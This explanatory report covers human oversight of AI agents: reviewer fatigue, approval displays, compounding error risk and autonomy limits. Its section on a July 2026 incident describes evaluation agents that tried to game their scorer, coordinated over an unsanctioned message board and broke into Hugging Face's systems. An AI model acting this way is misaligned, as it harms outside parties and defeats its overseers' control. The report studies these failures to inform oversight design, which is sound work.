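Errors that give no warning are especially hard to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect but passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. In the hospital,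 a rejected bank transfer is a visible failure, while an order for the wrong size of glove, correctly priced and paid for, is a silent defect.

Watching an agent work doesn't reliably prevent errors. In the first of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let 12 employees of a large technology company edit the browser agent's plan, follow its actions and take over at any point. Working with the agent, the employees still got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 answers were wrong.

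There is also some evidence that oversight helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages designed to manipulate them. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervising an agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed their attention and added mental load. That comparison is with people working alone, so it doesn't show how much supervisors improved on the agent working alone.

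### What users of deployed agents do

Anthropic reports that users outside the laboratory accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach, but even they must have looked at it.

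Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to judge. The sample includes only reports of damage, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

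Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers a more favourable interpretation. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of agent work between human inputs), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring and intervening, a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

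The interruption data show that people are present, but not that they would catch a dangerous action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Fewer interventions aren't always a bad sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

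People are less involved in agents' work on complex tasks, where there is more to check. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had any human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement. The study also covers only one company's models, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where a user can often test the result by running it.

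There is less data on Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take a person over an hour. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, found that only 2.9% of the Codex code changes that projects accepted that summer had a review record on GitHub. This is a rough measure of human review, because developers can read code without leaving a record and the count may include reviews by software.

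### The objection from policing

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, doubt that a person can check some kinds of AI work without giving up the time it saves. In policing, when face-matching software reports a possible match, an officer adds context that the software lacks and decides what to do, without repeating the software's calculation. But a general-purpose model that summarises a case file does analysis the officer would otherwise do. The officer has to read the file to find out whether the summary left out an important fact, and then the summary has saved no time. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to expect both the full benefit of automating analysis and meaningful human judgement over it.

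The argument is persuasive for summaries, where the worst errors are often omissions. It is weaker for work that takes longer to do than to check. The hospital's agent might spend an hour negotiating an order, and a clerk could confirm in seconds that the invoice matches the agreed price. But to confirm that the agent found the cheapest supplier, the clerk would have to repeat much of the search. Relins and Birks also write that automation is possible only to the extent that oversight is relaxed. An organisation could reasonably respond to that trade-off by giving up half the savings to keep half the checking.

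### Proposed remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Better displays have the most experimental support. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and had each person judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
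| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Extra information accounts for most of the improvement. Rearranging it had an estimated benefit of 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

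These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, rejecting 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen. One likely reason is that judging requests was the volunteers' only task and half the requests were unsafe. The testers met one dangerous command in the middle of other work, which is closer to a hospital clerk's day.

A better display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. The study measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Participants took less time to find errors (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These effect sizes are rough because the study had so few participants.

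Selective review tries to save attention for the actions that need it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions by coding agents. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 actions, then loses two percentage points with each further one until reliability reaches 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that a language model scored as riskiest let 42% through.

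Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no human reviewers took part. Anthropic's testers got worse with more prompts, as the model assumes, but they caught about 17% of dangerous actions at the start, not 100%. If the hospital's clerks were like them, a lighter workload would help only a little, because even a fresh reviewer would miss most dangerous actions.

Somebody also has to choose what to review. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe while another labelled only 45. Relins and Birks also point out that a routine incident summary becomes important when a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. Irreversibility is an easier criterion to apply. Anthropic's February study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible,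 which would mean 16 a month for the hospital's agent, although an agent that pays bills probably takes more of them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changing the reviewer's job as well as the screen. An organisation could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and bar them from giving approvals they benefit from. It could also test reviewers with planted errors like the order for 4,000 boxes of gloves, as airport security does with X-ray images of bags. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer might use the results to judge staff performance. Their proposals draw on research into aviation, vigilance and earlier automation. Anthropic, Hossain and Grunde-McLaughlin tested prompts and displays in their experiments, but not rotation, breaks or regular practice.

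Another proposal is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may like these systems less. The approach is also easier to apply to advice than to an agent halfway through a month of purchases.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and redesign the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The framework includes a template for recording who does what, which the researchers filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore help find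 gaps in a plan, but nobody measured whether using it reduced harm. The researchers also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of several agents.

The systemic layer would ease the hospital's workload most, because the work it requires doesn't grow in proportion to the number of actions. A purchasing officer could compare glove prices across all 50 agents in an hour a week, whether they had placed 300 orders or 15,000. But the hospital might pay an inflated price for a week before the officer noticed it.

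## How risk builds up over a long sequence of actions

A week of inflated glove prices can cost a hospital a lot of money without any single order looking wrong, because the loss shows only when somebody adds up the orders. Each order goes to an approved supplier, stays under the €5,000 approval threshold and arrives on time, so a clerk who read it would let it through.

Trajectory risk is the risk of harm from an agent's trajectory as a whole, including harm that no single action would cause. It also includes ordinary one-off mistakes, because a long run gives the agent more chances to make them. A reviewer can judge a single output, such as a summary, by comparing it with the file it summarises. To judge a trajectory, the reviewer also has to know what the agent did earlier, what its notes contain, what it can now access and what other agents are doing. Koch's test for any control on an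 agent is therefore whether it takes account of partial paths, sub-agents and accumulated state or only examines one prompt at a time.

### Where trajectory risk comes from

Errors accumulate when each step works on the result of the previous one. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for pairs of edits that should cancel out. One pair split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. Any difference from the original ledger was damage. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, and all 19 averaged 50%. Most of the damage came from a few severe errors that occurred without warning. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss. The models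 date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

An agent can also drift from its original goal. *Technical Report* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated stock trading, and every agent drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agents were told to maximise profit, but received news and messages from stakeholders that pressed them to buy low-emission stocks instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal almost perfectly. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to deviate from the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

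Drift can be the better outcome. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents in an emergency room to put insured patients first, then pressed them to prioritize by medical severity instead. An agent that drifted was treating the sickest people sooner. The drift measure tracks whether an agent follows its instructions, not whether those instructions are good. The researchers also found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

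Their takeover experiment resembles what happens when an agent stores errors in memory. If a hospital upgrades its agent to a better model but keeps the old notes, the new model continues from a history that another model wrote. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of past errors more directly. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, then rewrote the conversation so that it contained wrong answers at a chosen rate. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the models were wrong at the hundredth turn. Larger models were affected too, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, were not.

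Reasoning helps less to correct an earlier mistake when the agent has no other evidence to check it against. If a purchasing agent wrongly notes on day 4 that a supplier was late, it may reason correctly from that note on day 20 and still avoid the supplier.

Delayed feedback lets the agent repeat a mistake before anyone discovers it. If it orders the wrong size of glove every three days from day 3, and a nurse doesn't open the first box until week six, it will have placed ten wrong orders by day 30 without anyone noticing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that agents struggled in settings without clear feedback, though that observation is about models that are now old.

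An agent's access tends to grow during a long job. A hospital's purchasing department might let an agent add new suppliers to its list in the first week, because a ward needs an unusual catheter, and let it pay invoices in the second. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they allow the agent to send money to a company that nobody at the hospital has checked. Many organisations give those two powers to different employees for this reason, but may not think to do the same for software.

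Agents also affect one another. If the hospital runs 50 purchasing agents and each notices that gloves are getting scarce, each might sensibly order two extra weeks' supply for its ward. Together, these orders could empty the supplier's warehouse and cause the shortage they were meant to prevent.

### The simplest model

Suppose every action has the same chance p of containing a serious error, and no action affects any other. The agent gets one action right with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one serious error is therefore

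1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and the agent's 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one serious error is about 86%, and the hospital should expect two serious errors a month. If checks have an 80% chance of catching each error, whatever its kind and whether or not they catch the others, p falls to 0.02% and the chance of at least one serious error to about 33%. These error rates are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them.

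| Serious errors per action | Chance of at least one in 2,000 actions | Same, if checks catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 33% |
| 1% | Almost 100% | 98% |

The assumption about checks matters as much. Anthropic's paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a check that weak would only lower the risk from 86% to 82%.

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula the other way round, to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to some level s. In the notation used here, the answer is

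n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

For the hospital to have a 95% chance of a month without a serious error, the agent could make a serious error in only about one of every 39,000 actions. Few organisations could tell whether any of their employees meets that standard.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps leading models could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps, as in the table's top row. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may be more accurate. But each step only required looking up a number and adding it to a total, which is far easier than deciding whether a supplier's substitute catheter is suitable.

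Which actions to count in n is also debatable. If n includes only the 300 actions that place, change or pay for an order, the chance of a serious error without checks is 26% rather than 86%. The lower figure probably understates the risk, because the other 1,700 actions include writing notes as well as searching prices, and a wrong note can spoil many later orders.

### Errors that depend on one another

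The formula treats each action as independent, but an agent's errors often share a cause. Suppose that every serious error comes from a wrong note, that each wrong note causes ten serious errors, and that the agent writes one such note every five months on average. The hospital still averages two serious errors a month, but the chance of having any in a given month is about 18% instead of 86%, and a bad month brings ten errors instead of two or three. For the same average error rate, the formula therefore overstates the chance of a bad month and understates the number of errors in one.

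It also assumes that the error rate stays constant through the job, which researchers dispute. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. He withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's time-horizon data. In Hamilton's fit, every model's failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on.

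*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found the opposite. Across long runs by nine models, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last, and agents that made one error rarely recovered. Sinha and colleagues also saw accuracy fall from turn to turn. Both studies used artificial tasks, and most of Mittal's models were small or old, so the results are weak evidence about today's best agents.

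Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains why Hamilton's analysis can't settle the question. A curve of success against task length compares different tasks, which vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and each hour it fails on 10% of the remaining easy tasks and 50% of the remaining hard ones. In the first hour, 60 of the 200 attempts fail, or 30%. In the second, most of the remaining tasks are easy, and 34 of 140 attempts fail, or 24%. The overall failure rate falls even though the agent gets no more reliable on any task. Zhao proves that a falling curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

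Zhao then avoided this problem with an experiment that gave the model the same steps in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a chain of 24 or 48 calculations, each using the previous result. The first 24 were the same in both chains. The model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 calculations, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer list of numbers in the prompt. The models were small and the work was arithmetic, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that an agent handles the start of a long job as well as it would the same work alone.

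The size of the effect over whole tasks is also unclear. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested 10 models in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, had a success rate of 22.2% on long tasks, well below the 33% expected for a task four times as long if errors were independent. The paper treats such shortfalls as evidence that failures accelerate. But the same calculation applied to the average of all 10 models predicts about 34% success on long tasks, well below the actual 50.5%.

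### Self-correction, severity and shared blind spots

Agents sometimes notice their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. If the purchasing agent pays an invoice twice on Monday and recovers the money on Tuesday, the hospital has lost very little. If the agent caught half of its serious errors in time, the chance of at least one lasting error would fall from 86% to 63%. Mittal's agents rarely recovered, while Menon and colleagues saw GPT-5.1 return fully to its goal after taking over a run that had gone wrong. Recovery seems to depend on the model and the task, so the hospital would have to measure recovery on its own tasks.

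The formula also counts a lost €500 and a cancelled operation as one serious error each, so the hospital's managers should estimate a separate p for each kind of harm. If one serious error in 50 leads to a cancelled operation, two serious errors a month mean one cancelled operation about every two years. That figure is more useful to managers than 86%, because they can compare it with the number of operations already cancelled because of staff shortages.

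Adding a second check may reduce risk much less than expected, because it may miss the same errors as the first. If it catches 80% of the errors that the first check misses, the chance of a serious error drops from 33% to about 8%. If it catches only 20% of them, the chance drops to 27%, and if it catches none, the chance stays at 33%.

When both checks are AI models, they are likely to miss some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Using a model from a different company for the second check may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting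 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models and found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not shrink the models' shared blind spot.

These studies tested models on questions and claims, not on purchase orders, so the overlap in a hospital could be larger or smaller. A check against different evidence, such as signed delivery notes, should overlap less.

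### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills on practice targets, and meant each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

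The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered in the process that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. They built shared tools, agreed on rules for pausing work, and handed over their findings shortly before their runs ended. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. But METR found it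 hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was distraction, and by 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They believed that an automated scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating, and they hoped to find details about it at Hugging Face. METR had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The labelers marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group, with some agents counted more than once. The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to fool.

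Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited their actions on ethical grounds, and one blocked a plan to email a real person for access to data. METR found a handful that considered alerting a human and none that tried. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to fool the scorer.

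The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material. METR states that no removals mattered to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used AI agents for much of the reading. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. The counts of motives are therefore rough. The attack is much better established, since OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts of it.

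### What testing each agent alone would have missed

An assessor who tested one of these agents alone on an impossible task would probably have discovered that it was willing to cheat, because the agents began cheating before they found one another. That result would have been a serious warning, but it would not have revealed the scale of what followed.

When many agents try something that rarely works, at least one is likely to succeed, and the message board let the others use what that agent found. Suppose each agent had a 0.1% chance of finding working credentials for an outside system. A single agent would almost certainly fail in a test, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is about 70%, by the same formula as before. In the incident, one agent found working credentials and posted them for the rest.

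The other agents also changed what each agent was willing to do. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. Some cited their peers' behaviour as a reason, and many accepted assignments from agents that had no authority over them. An agent acting alone would not be influenced by peers in this way. One possible explanation, which METR mentions but did not investigate, is that the agents' training had included working with other agents.

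The agents communicated through a shared service for installing software, although they had separate tasks and working environments and a system diagram would have shown no connection between them. The hospital's 50 purchasing agents could communicate more easily if they could all write comments in the same supplier database. Even if their goals were harmless, one agent's mistaken comment about a supplier could change what the other 49 order.

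### What a one-time assessment can still establish

In many frameworks, much of the work is an assessment before deployment. Parts of that assessment remain valid throughout a long run because they cover facts the agent cannot change. The hospital can establish what the agent is for, whom a missed delivery could hurt and which laws apply. It can also establish limits that other systems enforce, such as the bank's refusal to pay out more than the account contains, provided the agent cannot change those limits.

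Bad test results are still informative. An agent that pays duplicate invoices in a ten-minute test isn't ready for a month of work, and one that cheats on an impossible task may also cheat on a difficult one.

Good results on short tests are weak evidence that an agent will perform well on long tasks. In the document experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 out of 100 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models Mittal tested, succeeded every time it had to follow a hidden chain of two or four steps, but in only 13% of attempts when the chain had 16. A hospital that chose its agent by a short trial could easily pick the one that does worse on long tasks.

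Longer trials help, but confirming a very low error rate takes a lot of testing. If an agent completes N actions without a serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/N, assuming independent errors. To confirm a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean actions, or six weeks of the agent's work. Confirming the one-in-39,000 rate needed for a 95% chance of a clean month would take about 117,000 clean actions, or nearly five years. The hospital could run 60 copies for a month instead, but copies that share a model and a set of old orders may also share errors, which would make the test less informative than its size suggests.

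Fitting a curve to results from shorter tests doesn't avoid this problem. Hamilton compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, and Ord reports that their estimates of the task length for 99% reliability differed by a factor of 20.

Other findings go out of date during the run. A list of the agent's permissions may be wrong as soon as somebody grants another one. A review of its notes covers only the notes that existed at the time, and a test of the model doesn't cover a newer model that inherits those notes. The hospital might also approve one agent in January and have 50 by June, each of which passed the same individual test. A month-long rehearsal with all 50 on last year's orders would uncover some of the problems between them, but not a glove shortage caused by their own over-ordering, because the suppliers' stock in those records doesn't change when the agents place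 orders.

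## Setting limits on an agent's autonomy and authority

Testing can't reveal everything a hospital's purchasing agents might do in a month, but the hospital can limit the damage by deciding beforehand what the agents may spend, change and commit to, and which actions need a person's approval.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what an agent can do, autonomy is how far it proceeds without human input, and authority is what its deployer permits it to access, change, spend or commit to. Suppose the hospital's agent may order up to €20,000 of supplies a month, and a clerk approves every order. If the hospital installs a better model, the agent becomes more capable and may find cheaper gloves, but its autonomy and authority stay the same. If the clerk stops approving orders and reads a report every Friday instead, only the agent's autonomy grows. Raising the budget to €50,000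 while the clerk still approves every order increases only its authority.

Employers already distinguish between what people are able to do and what they are permitted to do. An experienced buyer may know which scanner to order and still need a director's signature. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents at ExxonMobil. Its procedure first rates an agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy, and then lowers the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the organisation has to redesign the application. In the paper's example, the team rated a deployed data engineering agent as highly capable but deliberately held it to a lower level of autonomy.

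Zheng and colleagues' ceiling on autonomy is debatable. A simple program that reorders gloves whenever a shelf is half empty can run unattended for years because it can't do much else, but their table would let a system with so little reasoning act only when somebody calls it. The table overlooks that low authority can make up for low capability. High capability can also weaken a limit on authority, as in the July incident, when agents turned a service for installing software into a message board without permission.

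### What scales of autonomy measure

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user, and argue that developers can choose the level regardless of the agent's capability. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) adopt these levels and add a second scale for agency, meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. Their term is close to authority as defined here.

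| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: autonomy allowed | Safin and Balta: agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Does a single task when called | Works only with the text it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | Advises, while people act | Uses safe local tools |
| 3 | Consultant: gives direction when the agent asks | Acts under supervision | Reads outside sources |
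| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Makes changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | Makes decisions within policies set beforehand | Makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

A "level 4" agent on Feng and colleagues' scale would ask the hospital before taking consequential actions, but one on Zheng and colleagues' scale would not. Feng and colleagues' second-highest level of autonomy can therefore still have a human in the loop. This depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, a problem Feng and colleagues list as open.

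An agent's level on an autonomy scale is a poor measure of the harm it could do. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. They also compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single click of approval to do so. The first is one level higher on the scale, but the two pose similar risks.

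Some autonomy scales actually measure capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy by the complexity of the tasks it can reliably handle without help. By that definition, a better model would make the hospital's agent more autonomous even if the clerk still approved every order. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

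The test Feng and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. An evaluator gradually adds human help until the agent passes, then assigns a level based on how much help it needed. A better model needs less help, so the test partly measures capability. Their proposed "autonomy certificates" may be more useful to a deployer. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, so the hospital couldn't rely on it after adding a payment tool in the second week.

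### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government has published guidance that treats autonomy and authority separately. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to a summary from Conventus Law.

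The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which has four dimensions and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. The new version adds coverage of risks from groups of agents, ways to detect careless approval, advice on choosing between types of control, and many of the case studies.

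1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation chooses suitable tasks and limits the agent's tools, data and freedom to plan.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It assigns responsibilities and decides where a person must approve an action.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds in safeguards, tests the whole workflow, introduces the agent gradually and monitors it.
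4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact about problems, and trains staff so that they keep their basic skills.

IMDA intends organisations to go back to earlier dimensions when monitoring turns up a problem.

To assess risk before deployment, IMDA separates factors that affect the severity of a failure from factors that affect its likelihood. Severity factors include access to sensitive data, whether the agent can change records or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted outside content. Broadly, more authority makes failures more severe and more autonomy makes them more likely, so the hospital can reduce its expected loss by limiting either.

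IMDA recommends restricting which tools and systems the agent can use, making it follow a written procedure instead of inventing its own, and confining it to an environment where a malfunction can't spread. It also accepts that conventional software with fixed steps may suit some tasks better than an agent. Somebody has to judge whether the residual risk is tolerable, whatever limits are set.

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, so the framework reserves human approval for certain checkpoints. These include high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as payments, and any others that the user chooses. Unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, also triggers a request for approval. This last trigger would help the hospital catch mistakes that nobody had thought to prohibit, such as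 an order for ten times the usual number of catheters.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, and suggests that reviewers give written reasons for high-risk decisions. It also recommends detecting careless approval by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond.

### What Singapore's case studies show

Dayos, a company that sells business automation, used an agent to replace its system for handling internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scheme is sensible overall,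 but Dayos puts access requests in the lowest-risk group because they are reversible, even though withdrawing access doesn't undo the disclosure of files someone has already read.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits the total its payroll agent can pay. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum combined bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any the credential doesn't allow. The agent sees only reference numbers, never salaries or bank details.

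Other companies limit what an agent can decide or reach. At a private bank owned by OCBC, agents draft memos on the source of a client's wealth, but people make all the decisions. The drug company MSD confines agents in third-party software to that software's own systems by default. Tencent's coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and the approval lasts only one session.

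One case study is in tension with IMDA's own advice to give agents minimal access. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate across teams, but puts much tighter limits on the agent that talks to outsiders. Such broad internal access may be worth the risk to a small company, but in a hospital it would expose patient records to a purchasing agent that doesn't need them.

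The case studies show that such limits are workable, but not how much harm they prevent. The companies described their own systems, and none of the case studies reports how many harmful actions its limits blocked or compares tight limits with looser ones.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its current task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Organisations settled for permissions based on people's jobs because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so the software that assigns it can work out the permissions at the same time.

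*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out several levels at which an organisation can apply the principle. In the hospital, these levels would determine whether the agent has a payment tool, whether it may use the tool at a given step, whom it may pay and how much, what data it gets back, and what it may delegate to a sub-agent. The limits on recipient and amount matter most here, because a general permission to make payments covers both €40 to a regular supplier and €40,000 to a stranger.

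Agents make least privilege harder because they choose their own plans. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of an agent that could draft a report from local records or send the records to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be too broad, because the agent could draft the report without disclosing the records. Agents also don't reliably choose the option that needs less access. In a test cited by *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

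### Why access systems for people fit agents badly

The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and a risk management framework for agents tenth. According to their paper, existing permission systems suit agents poorly, partly because they assume that people hold stable roles and use computers in fairly predictable ways. An agent may exist only briefly and work across several organisations. Employees could also spend much of their day approving actions that they didn't initiate.

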